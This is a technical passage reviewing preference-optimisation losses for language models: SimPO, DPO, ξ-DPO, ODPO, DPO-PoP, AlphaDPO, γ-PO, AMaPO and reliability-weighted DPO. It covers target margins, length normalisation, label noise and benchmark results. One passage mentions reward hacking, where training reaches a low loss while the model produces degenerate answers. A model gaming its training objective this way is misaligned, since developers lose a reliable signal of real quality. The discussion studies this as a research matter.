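The ratio $|y_l|/|y_w|$ should be about right on many pairs, because a longer answer contributes more terms to the gradient and so tends to have a larger one. If gradient norm were exactly proportional to answer length, the ratio would equal $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the centre of the usable range. Yuan and colleagues therefore expect SimPO to behave better than DPO when the preferred and rejected answers differ strongly in length. In their runs on Reddit summaries, however, the average log-probabilities of both answers fell together under SimPO, as they did under length-normalised IPO.

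Length normalisation also affects which pairs the model learns from. Suppose a model gives every token an average log-probability of −1.5, and the two answers have 300 and 200 tokens. Their totals are −450 and −300. In a loss without a reference model or length normalisation, at $\beta=0.1$, the gradient factor is almost exactly 1 if the longer answer is preferred. If the shorter answer is preferred, the factor is 0.0000003, because that answer's total is already much higher. The model therefore learns almost entirely from pairs in which the longer answer won, which encourages it to write longer answers.

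Meng and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. When they trained SimPO without length normalisation, the preferred answer's average log-probability was lower than the rejected answer's on pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. With normalisation, it was higher at all length differences. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with normalisation. DPO lies in between because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of the effect of length.

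### SimPO against DPO

Meng and colleagues compared the losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, in both the Base and Instruct setups. They trained every model for one epoch with batches of 128 pairs.

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: before / DPO / SimPO | Arena-Hard: before / DPO / SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4% / 15.1% / 21.5% | 1.3% / 10.4% / 16.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1% / 26.8% / 32.1% | 12.6% / 16.3% / 21.0% |
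| Llama-3-Base | 6.2% / 18.2% / 22.0% | 3.3% / 15.9% / 23.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0% / 40.3% / 44.7% | 22.3% / 32.6% / 33.8% |

SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in every setup, 3.6 to 4.8 points above the best of the other losses, with standard errors of about 1.0 to 1.4 points. Its smallest lead over DPO was on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct, where the 95% intervals overlap (32.0–35.9 for SimPO and 30.3–34.8 for DPO).

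CPO beat SimPO once, on Arena-Hard with Mistral-Instruct, by 22.6% to 21.0%. CPO's answers there were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four setups, by up to 26%.

The hyperparameter search favoured SimPO. Meng and colleagues considered two values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO but only three values of $\beta$ for DPO, with the same four learning rates for both. Independent comparisons with equal tuning are therefore an important check.

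When Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 came to depend on the length correction. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 53.7% and DPO's was 48.2%, a slightly wider gap than with the original labels. Without the correction, both scored 47.5%, whereas SimPO had led by 40.5% to 37.9% with the original labels. SimPO's answers were about 11% shorter than DPO's.

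The best SimPO model, trained from Gemma-2-9B-it, was also submitted to Chatbot Arena, where humans vote on responses. SimPO training moved Gemma-2-9B-it from 36th to 25th place, the highest rank of any model under 10 billion parameters in September 2024. This is evidence that the gains did not come only from the biases of AI judges. However, no DPO version was submitted for comparison. On Arena-Hard, the DPO version of the same model scored 58.9%, almost the same as SimPO's 59.1%, so the votes are stronger evidence for preference training on these data than for SimPO in particular.

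### Separating the margin from the normalisation

Meng and colleagues removed each of SimPO's two changes in turn and later added each one to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with a constant margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
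| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |

SimPO depends more on length normalisation than on its target margin. Without length normalisation, the model wrote long, repetitive text and scored below DPO in both setups, whereas removing only the margin still left it above DPO in both. The margin added 4.7 points on Mistral-Base, where the best $\gamma$ was 1.6, but only 1.2 points on Mistral-Instruct, where the best $\gamma$ was 0.3. The 1.2-point difference could be due to chance.

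Adding a constant margin to DPO did not improve its score in one setup and lowered it in the other. Meng and colleagues point out that DPO already has a margin for each pair, equal to $\beta$ times the reference model's log-probability gap.

Length normalisation alone brought DPO within half a point of SimPO on Mistral-Base, so DPO could gain nearly all of SimPO's advantage there while keeping the reference model. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change lowered DPO's score by 5 points. Meng and colleagues relate this to answer lengths in the data. Preferred and rejected answers differ markedly in length in the Base data but have similar lengths in the Instruct data, which leaves little length bias to correct. This explains why normalisation didn't help DPO on Mistral-Instruct, but it doesn't explain the 5-point drop.

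### How large the margin should be

As the target margin $\gamma$ increased on Mistral-Base, SimPO's reward ranked a growing share of held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers and spread out the reward gaps. Meng and colleagues found that this could eventually make the model degenerate. They suggest a trade-off between matching the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

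The gradient formula would predict the falling probabilities for pairs prone to displacement. A larger margin keeps its weighting factor high for longer, and each additional step in the same direction further lowers the probability of the preferred answer. The target margin can therefore correct more rankings while worsening likelihood displacement.

SimPO has no term that limits this. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs but warn of reward hacking, in which the model reaches a low loss but gives degenerate answers. A likelihood term is an obvious safeguard, but it can worsen open-ended chat even as it helps on tasks with few correct answers. When they added one with Llama-3-Instruct on the ArmoRM labels, the score on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but the length-controlled win rate dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%.

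### How β changes the meaning of the margin

SimPO's $\gamma$ is hard to interpret without $\beta$. The reward gap reaches $\gamma$ when the answers' average log-probabilities differ by $\gamma/\beta$, so this ratio is the margin on the model's own log-probability scale. The next table gives the ratio for the settings Meng and colleagues chose. The last column shows how many times as likely the preferred answer's tokens must be as the rejected answer's, on geometric average, to reach the margin.

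| Setup | β | γ | γ/β | Required ratio per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.35 |

The last setup has by far the largest $\gamma$ but the second-smallest requirement. Raising $\beta$ without changing $\gamma$ lowers the margin.

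$\beta$ also determines which pairs drive the training, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *ξ-DPO*. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two average log-probabilities, the strength of SimPO's push is

$$\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$$

Ignoring $\gamma$, raising $\beta$ from 5 to 10 reduces the strength for a correctly ranked pair with $\Delta=0.5$ from 0.38 to 0.07, and increases the strength for a wrongly ranked pair with $\Delta=-0.5$ from 4.6 to 9.9. Doubling $\beta$ therefore more than doubles the strength for the wrongly ranked pair and reduces it almost to zero for the correctly ranked one. Fan and colleagues describe this as a hidden filter and argue that the best $\beta$ therefore depends on how the gaps in a dataset are distributed.

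The factor $\beta$ in front also changes the speed of training. Kruzhilov (2026) demonstrates this for DPO in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* and notes that SimPO's gradient has the same form. With plain gradient descent on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first gradient's size was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. In theory, a very small $\beta$ lets the model move furthest from the reference model, but here the steps were so small that the model barely changed. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW hide part of this effect.

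A search over $\beta$ at a single learning rate therefore mixes two influences, and loss values from different $\beta$ are not comparable. Kruzhilov describes two DPO runs on UltraFeedback with nearly identical validation losses. One had about three times the KL divergence from the reference model, and their length-controlled win rates differed by about 14 points.

Fan and colleagues also claim that the right $\gamma$ depends on how far apart the answers in the data are. When they trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on pairs with small gaps, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%. On pairs with large gaps, the win rate stayed between 30% and 31%. But they used $\beta=2$ for the small-gap pairs and $\beta=10$ for the large-gap pairs. The run with the 3% win rate therefore had a target margin of $\gamma/\beta=3$, which requires the preferred answer's tokens to be on average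 about 20 times as likely as the rejected answer's. No run on the large-gap pairs had a target above 0.6. The difference in how much $\gamma$ mattered may therefore come from $\beta$ rather than the data.

### Reading the margin off the data

Fan and colleagues propose to replace $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a single number that developers can compute before training. Their loss, ξ-DPO, divides the difference between the average log-probabilities $a_w$ and $a_l$ by the size of their sum:

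$$m=\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both averages by $\beta$ would leave it unchanged, so $\beta$ drops out. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\xi\text{-}\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)^2\big]$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their value. Below the target $\xi$, the loss behaves like IPO's squared error. Above it, the pull back towards the target almost vanishes, much as SLiC-HF's hinge loss switches off.

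To choose $\xi$, developers compute $m$ for every training pair with the starting model and take a high percentile. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for pairs labelled by a strong reward model, which they expect to have small gaps, and the 99.9th for pairs labelled by a weaker one. Their length-controlled win rates are:

| Model and labels | ξ | DPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
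| Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM | 0.90 | 40.2% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-Instruct, PairRM | 0.45 | 20.3% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM | 0.35 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, ArmoRM | 0.28 | 70.4% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

ξ-DPO gained 2 to 3 points over SimPO in each case, without a search over two settings. AlphaDPO, whose margins differ from pair to pair, did slightly better on the third row and slightly worse on the others.

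The most informative test replaced LeakyReLU with a plain squared error, which penalises overshoot as IPO does. On Llama-3-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the untrained model's 24.0%. Switching the push off completely beyond the target gave 57.2%. For this loss, it hardly matters whether the push stops entirely or almost entirely, but pulling well-separated answers back together severely damages performance. IPO scored 46.8% in Meng and colleagues' tests on the same kind of data, so exact targets do not always do this much damage.

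To choose $\xi$, developers must correctly classify their data as having large or small gaps, but the measured gaps don't identify the right category. On the ArmoRM data, moving from the 95th to the 90th percentile lowered the win rate by only about 1 point, but using the 99.9th led to repetitive text and a win rate of 19.2%. Using the 95th on the Mistral data gave 29.3%, slightly below SimPO. Yet the 95th percentile of $m$ is 0.33 for the Llama data with supposedly large gaps and 0.35 for the Llama data with supposedly small ones. The Mistral data, also in the large-gap category, have the lowest value, 0.23.

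ξ-DPO doesn't escape the limit on constant margins either. Training treats the denominator of $m$ as a constant, so each step has the same direction as SimPO's, and the weight ratio is again $|y_l|/|y_w|$. Fan and colleagues nevertheless show training curves in which the preferred answer's reward rises steadily while the rejected answer's falls. If these curves plot the rewards as ξ-DPO defines them, $a_w/|a_w+a_l|$ and $a_l/|a_w+a_l|$, they are bound to mirror each other, because the two always add up to −1. On the invented pair, the preferred answer's reward by this definition rises from −0.57 to −0.48 while the answer itself becomes 148 times less likely.

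## Margins that differ from pair to pair

SimPO and the other losses with a fixed target margin set the same requirement for every pair, whether the preferred answer is far better than the rejected one or barely better. The usual label gives them no reason to do otherwise, since it records which answer won and not by how much. Several newer losses give each pair $i$ its own target margin $\gamma_i$:

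$$\ell_i=-\log\sigma(\rho_i-\gamma_i)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the pair's reward gap, as defined in DPO or SimPO. In most of these losses, the margin is larger for pairs with a clearer preference.

At the end of training on the invented pair, DPO's reward gap is 1.7 and the factor that scales its gradient is 0.15. An offset of 1 raises this factor to $\sigma(1-1.7)=0.33$, which more than doubles the step. As with a constant margin, the step's direction doesn't change, even when the margin is computed from the model's own probabilities, as long as no gradient flows through it. Varying the margin therefore changes only how much each pair counts in the combined step, and the benefit depends on the information used to set the margins.

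### Can anyone measure the strength of a preference?

With only one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, even if the label was nearly random. It is therefore reasonable to vary the margin, but doing so requires a trustworthy measure of how strong each preference is.

The strength annotators assign to a preference gives some indication of whether another annotator will agree with it. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators rated each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). They set aside one annotator's vote and looked at pairs where all the others preferred the same response. The remaining annotator agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their average strength was at most 1.5,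 and 100% of the time when it was higher.

So stronger ratings predict more reproducible labels. But even slight preferences were reproduced far more often than chance, which weakens the argument for largely ignoring them. The test also left out votes where the other annotators disagreed, so it overstates agreement on the most ambiguous pairs.

AI annotators are less consistent. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 was used to label which of two preferences was stronger. Excluding ties, its judgements matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

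The model's own reward gap is an even weaker guide. After Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO, its reward gaps on test pairs had a correlation of only 0.29 with UltraFeedback's score differences. Even so, three of the losses below derive their margins from the model's current reward gaps.

### Offsets from external scores

DPO with an offset (ODPO) takes the margin from scores that someone else has given the two answers. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, define it as

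$$\gamma_i=\alpha f\big(\mathrm{score}(x,y_w)-\mathrm{score}(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They derive the loss by adding random noise to each implicit reward. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that the preferred answer's noisy reward is higher, while ODPO uses the probability that it is higher by at least $\gamma_i$. As Khorasani and colleagues point out about losses of this kind, that is not the probability of observing a particular strength rating. A proper model of the ratings would also need boundaries between the categories.

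In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and used the logarithm for $f$. If $d$ is the difference in scores, the gradient factor becomes

$$\sigma(\log d-\rho_i)=\frac{d}{d+e^{\rho_i}}$$

which is $d/(1+d)$ at the start of training. A difference of 2 gives a factor of 0.67, compared with DPO's 0.5, and a difference of 0.05 gives 0.05. The offset is negative whenever $d$ is below 1. Although the stated aim is to demand more from clear preferences, this version works largely by discounting near-ties.

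The first test trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using scores from a sentiment classifier. Negative reviews scored between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2, so pairs with the same sentiment always had a negative offset. Amini and colleagues trained models with each loss at 14 values of $\beta$, sampled twice from every model, and plotted positive sentiment against KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced 100%, 66% and 100% of the best trade-offs, meaning the points that no other point beat on both measures, with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 training pairs respectively.

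In a second test, on reducing toxic text from GPT-Neo-2.7B, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer.

In both tests, the classifier that set the offsets also graded the results, while DPO was trained only on which answer had scored higher. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from the effect of having the scores. A fairer baseline would have used the scores in DPO too, for instance by removing the pairs with the closest scores before training.

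The summarisation test used human quality ratings on a seven-point scale instead, with GPT-4 as the judge of the resulting summaries. On 100 Reddit posts, ODPO beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the advantage is small and uncertain.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Numerical ratings are hard to calibrate, since one annotator's "strong" may be another's "slight". Chittepu and colleagues propose showing annotators two preferences and asking which is stronger, and they call the resulting loss DPO-PoP (preference over preferences). The gap on the weaker preference becomes the target margin for the stronger one:

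$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PoP}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\rho_{\mathrm{strong}}-\mathrm{clip}_{[0,10]}(\bar\rho_{\mathrm{weak}})\big)\Big]$$

A slowly updated copy of the model computes $\bar\rho_{\mathrm{weak}}$, and clipping keeps it between 0 and 10. Without these two safeguards, the loss could explode.

Only the stronger preference in each comparison receives a gradient. If developers draw the two preferences at random, a preference at the 90th percentile of strength is the stronger one in about 90% of its comparisons, and one at the 10th percentile in about 10%. Random pairing therefore trains the model mostly on strong preferences. Iterative sampling instead compares every preference with the same number of weaker ones.

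The main experiment derived its comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores, then discarded the scores. The next table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six runs. UltraRM is a reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate against DPO, judged by UltraRM |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.7% ± 0.7 | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 11.7% ± 1.0 | 54.9% |
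| Margin equal to the score difference | 12.4% ± 0.7 | 61.3% |
| No margin, loss multiplied by the score difference | 11.0% ± 0.8 | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 12.3% ± 0.7 | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random pairing | 14.2% ± 1.1 | 62.4% |

The method in the third row is ODPO without the logarithm. It clearly beat the fixed margin when UltraRM scored the responses, but barely did so on AlpacaEval 2. DPO-PoP did best with random pairing, whose lead over iterative sampling suggests that the choice of training pairs matters as much as the margin. Weighting by preference strength alone, by multiplying the loss by the score difference, brought little benefit.

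DPO-PoP trained for twice as many steps as the baselines. When Chittepu and colleagues doubled the baselines' training, the best UltraRM win rate among them was 59.5%, so the extra steps don't explain the lead.

In a smaller test with 5,000 preferences and GPT-4.1 as the annotator, DPO-PoP had an UltraRM win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for score-based margins. The length-controlled win rates, 11.1% and 10.4%, were too close to tell the two methods apart. Neither experiment used human annotators, so the claim that such comparisons are easier for annotators remains untested.

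Tests with corrupted comparisons raise doubts about how much the strength labels contribute. Flipping comparisons at random lowered DPO-PoP's win rate, as expected. But when Chittepu and colleagues made flips more likely for preferences of similar strength, the win rate with random pairing was 56% at the lowest noise level and 59% at the highest. At the highest level, even two preferences whose strengths differed by 4 points would be ordered correctly only 56% of the time. They interpret the result as robustness, but it could also mean accurate comparisons added little in those runs.

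### Dividing by the uncertainty of a prompt

A strong rating may mean less on a vague prompt, where people want different things. Khorasani and colleagues therefore combine a margin based on the strength rating $k$ with a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. They test two versions:

$$\text{advantage-only:}\;\;\frac{\rho_i}{q(x)}-\tau k\qquad\qquad\text{whole-residual:}\;\;\frac{\rho_i-\tau k}{q(x)}$$

Either expression goes inside the logistic function, and $\tau$ converts ratings into margins. A larger $q$ raises the required reward gap in the advantage-only version. In the whole-residual version, the required gap stays at $\tau k$, but the loss becomes less sensitive to whether the pair meets it. For the invented pair with a margin of 1, doubling $q$ from 1 to 2 reduces the gradient factor from 0.33 to 0.27 in the advantage-only version and to 0.21 in the whole-residual version.

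Learning $q$ takes five extra training runs. Each pilot model trains on four fifths of the prompts and then computes reward gaps for the rest. Using features of the prompt, a small network learns to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 that best fits the difference between these gaps and the margins. The final model trains with the scale frozen.

Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that $q$ measures human uncertainty, because the fitted scale may instead reflect task difficulty or errors by the pilot models. They prove that one pair of answers cannot determine a prompt's scale, even with exact comparison scores. Only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 prompts meet the condition for determining it. In their theoretical example, differences in answer length alone produce different scales, so they also built a length-normalised version.

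They compared the losses using Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, with a reward model called Skywork as the judge. These are win rates against DPO on 800 prompts:

| Loss | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin from strength ratings | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Advantage-only | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Whole-residual, length-normalised | 61.5% | 65.3% |

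Human strength ratings alone did little for DPO. ODPO's 95% interval included 50% at both sizes, and the simpler strength-based margin beat DPO only at 8B. Adding length normalisation to that margin, with $q$ fixed at 1, gave 56.6% at 8B, still below SimPO, which uses no ratings. The learned scale raised this to 65.3%. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.8% to 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO.

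The gain from the scale is the most interesting result here because both versions use the same ratings. But each result comes from a single training run, the baselines were not fully retuned, and the five pilot runs used computing time that the other losses did not get.

### Margins from the model's own probabilities

Most preference datasets have no strength ratings, so other losses estimate the margin from quantities that training already produces. Comparisons between these losses and SimPO or DPO are cleaner because they involve no additional labels.

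AlphaDPO starts from SimPO and brings back the reference model to set the margin. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, define the loss as

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{AlphaDPO}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\rho_i-\gamma-\alpha M_i^*\big)\big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is SimPO's reward gap and $M_i^*$ is DPO's reward gap, standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A pair on which the model has improved more than average since the start of training gets a larger margin. A pair on which it has moved against the label gets a smaller one.

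Leaving out the standardisation and length normalisation shows what this does. With $\delta_\theta$ and $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the log-probability gaps of the model and the reference, the argument of the logistic function becomes

$$\beta\big((1-\alpha)\,\delta_\theta+\alpha\,\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\gamma$$

The gradient factor now depends less on the model's current gap, so the push weakens more slowly as a pair improves. For the invented pair at its end, with $\gamma=0$, the factor is 0.18 at $\alpha=0$ and 0.34 at $\alpha=0.5$. At $\alpha=1$, which Wu and colleagues describe as aligning with DPO, the factor would not depend on the model, so the push would never weaken.

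The AlphaDPO ablations cast doubt on the idea that the margin captures how strong each preference is. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM labels, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 55.6% and AlphaDPO 58.7%. A margin that grew with the reference model's gap gave 56.3%, and so did one that shrank with it. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the shrinking margin scored 32.2%, close to AlphaDPO's 32.3%, while the growing one scored 28.6%. If opposite rules can help equally, some of the benefit may come from the extra tuning or from spreading out the weights.

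Dynamic target margins, or γ-PO, depend on the current reward gap. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the margins for a batch solve

$$\min_{\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\ldots}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma(\rho_i-\gamma_i)\big]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),\qquad p_i=\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j\gamma_j}$$

with $p_0$ as the uniform distribution. The first term lowers margins, most strongly where the reward gap is small or negative. The second keeps them similar to one another. The formula alone doesn't stop all the margins from falling together, since equal margins satisfy the second term at any level, so the code presumably fixes their overall size. In Sun and colleagues' plots, the margins rise with the reward gap within a limited range. The method can be added to either DPO or SimPO and lengthens training by less than 1%.

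AMaPO applies the opposite rule. Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, argue that existing losses waste effort on pairs that are already in the right order and push too weakly on the others. With $\mu$ and $s$ as the mean and standard deviation of the reward gaps in a batch, they compute

$$u_i=\max\Big(\frac{\mu-\rho_i}{s}\,\mu,\;0\Big),\qquad \gamma_i=\begin{cases}\beta e^{u_i}&\text{if }u_i>0\\0&\text{if }u_i=0\end{cases}$$

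The exponential makes the margin act almost like an on-off switch. At $\beta=3$, near the best value reported, with a mean gap of 1, the gradient factor is 0.88 just below the mean and 0.27 at the mean. If the standard deviation is 2, a pair with a gap of −2 gets a margin of 13 and a gradient factor of almost 1. The formula also assumes that the mean gap is positive. If it is negative, as can happen early in training, the pairs above the mean get the margins instead.

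The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In each cell, the first figure is SimPO's in the same work.

| Model | AlphaDPO | γ-PO | AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | – | – | 22.0% → 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Base | – | – | 21.5% → 24.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.8% → 46.6% | – | 44.7% → 46.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 55.6% → 58.7% | 54.3% → 55.4% | – |
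| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30.2% → 32.3% | 29.3% → 31.2% | 32.1% → 34.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 72.4% → 73.4% | 70.9% → 72.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 33.3% → 39.0% | – |

Every change is positive, but most are only 1 to 3 points, and Sun and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.4. AMaPO and γ-PO improve Mistral-7B-Instruct by similar amounts, although they move the margins in opposite directions.

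AMaPO's gains are less certain than they look. Deng and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline, but their DPO and SimPO win rates match Meng and colleagues' published figures to the decimal in all four setups. They probably copied those figures, in which case the comparison mixes results from two training and evaluation pipelines. The same doubt applies to their finding that AlphaDPO did worse than SimPO on both Base models, by 4.3 points with Mistral and 0.3 with Llama.

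Their ablations on Llama-3-8B avoid this problem because they are internal. On the Base model, removing any part of the margin rule lowered the win rate. On the Instruct model, three of the four reduced versions beat the full method's win rate of 46.1%. The best of these, at 48.6%, dropped the rule that sets the margin to zero for pairs above the mean, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7.

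AMaPO improved ranking in several tests. On RM-Bench, which checks whether a model ranks the better of two subtly different answers higher, Llama-3-8B-Base scored 58.6% with AMaPO, 56.9% with SimPO and 54.6% with DPO. But on held-out pairs from the training distribution, the same model ranked slightly fewer correctly with AMaPO (77.3%) than with SimPO (78.1%).

γ-PO has had one outside test. When Khorasani and colleagues applied it to DPO, it won 54.6% of comparisons with plain DPO at 1B and 49.8% at 8B.

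### What happens to a mislabelled pair

Suppose an annotator had swapped the labels of the invented pair. A model that ranked the two answers correctly, with a reward gap of 1.7, would have a gap of −1.7 under the swapped labels. The next table compares the push on this pair with the push on a correctly labelled pair whose gap is 1.7. The last two rows use simple margins of 0 and 2 to represent the two opposite rules.

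| Rule | Factor, mislabelled pair | Factor, correct pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.85 | 0.15 | 5.5 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Margin of 2 only where the model contradicts the label | 0.98 | 0.15 | 6.3 |
| Margin of 2 only where the model agrees with the label | 0.85 | 0.57 | 1.5 |

DPO already pushes much harder on the mislabelled pair, whose factor is close to its maximum of 1. AMaPO follows the third rule, and so does HyPO, which clips the reference model's negative gaps to zero. These losses amplify label noise, mainly because they give correct pairs relatively little weight. AlphaDPO and γ-PO are closer to the last rule, which reduces the influence of wrong labels but still trains the model towards them. Lowering the mislabelled pair's factor to 0.15 would require a margin of −3.4.

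AMaPO has the advantage when the label is right and the model is wrong, because it concentrates training on the model's error, while AlphaDPO and γ-PO give that error less weight. The reward gap alone isn't enough to determine whether the label or the model is wrong.

External scores are an independent check on the label only if they come from a different source. In Amini and colleagues' experiments, the scores also determine which answer is preferred. A large scoring error therefore reverses the label and gives the reversed pair a large offset.

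Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO on Mistral-7B-Instruct after flipping 10% or 20% of the labels. Each score below is the average of the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard. Robust SimPO corrects for flipped labels, assuming their overall rate is known.

| Loss | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
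| SimPO with γ-PO | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |
| Robust SimPO | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |

γ-PO had the highest score at each noise level, but it also lost slightly more than SimPO as noise increased. It kept most of its initial lead and did not make training less sensitive to wrong labels. On Arena-Hard alone, it did hold up better, falling by 1.0 point against SimPO's 2.0.

Sun and colleagues also present γ-PO as a form of label smoothing, in which the loss includes a probability $\varepsilon$ that each label is wrong. Their formula for $\varepsilon$ does not support this for near-ties that the model ranks correctly. With a reward gap of 1, lowering the margin from 1 to 0.9 gives an $\varepsilon$ of about −0.03, but a probability cannot be negative. The formula comes from setting the γ-PO loss equal to the label-smoothed loss. Setting their gradients equal would give a positive $\varepsilon$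 and a sounder argument, since lowering the margin and smoothing the labels both weaken the push to widen the reward gap.

The published version of *AMaPO* has no experiment with flipped labels, although its rule is the most exposed to them.

### Estimating how reliable each label is

A loss can also treat the label itself as uncertain. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the label transmits the true preference. If the model assigns probability $p_i=\sigma(\rho_i)$ to the labelled order, the probability of seeing that label is

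$$w_ip_i+(1-w_i)(1-p_i)$$

At $w_i=1$, this is DPO. At 0.5, the pair has no effect on training, and below 0.5 it pushes the model in the opposite direction to the label. No finite target margin can reverse the direction in this way.

If each pair's weight were unconstrained, the model could discount any label, so the loss penalises weights below 1. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so a label can be completely reversed for a finite penalty. Training begins with an ordinary DPO run and then alternates between updating the weights and the model. Before computing the weights, the method divides the reward gaps by a robust estimate of their spread, because the gaps tend to grow during training and would otherwise make more and more labels look wrong.

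Any pair that the model ranks the same way as the label keeps a weight of exactly 1. Suppose the method starts to treat labels as doubtful at a standardised gap of −1, and the penalty stops growing at a weight of 0.5. If a pair's gap stayed at −2, its weight would go from 1 to 0.73, 0.56, 0.26 and then 0 over four updates, at which point the label would count as reversed.

Having only one annotation per pair limits how well any method can identify wrong labels. Even if the true reward gap $d$ were known and flipped labels were as common as correct ones, the lowest possible error rate would be $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is 15% at a gap of 1.7 and 1% at a gap of 4.6. Luo and colleagues show that recovering every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires gaps of about $\log n$, which is 11 for a dataset the size of UltraFeedback. The method can therefore correct clear mistakes but cannot settle near-ties,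 the pairs that motivated varying the margin.

They also prove that the method finds the true direction of preference even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes a linear model whose initial fit already points the right way, and a language model does not automatically meet either condition. In their language-model experiments, they flipped 10–30% of the labels. The method's win rate did not fall as they flipped more labels, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the original labels. The method also matched the strongest recent alternative, and most of the labels it corrected were wrong.

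This is better evidence of robustness than γ-PO's, and the method needs no strength ratings. But random flips are a favourable test, because the model can still learn the right pattern from the unflipped labels. If annotators consistently favour confident but false answers, the initial DPO model will learn the same preference. The wrong labels will then keep their full weight, and the method may reverse the few correct labels that conflict with that preference.

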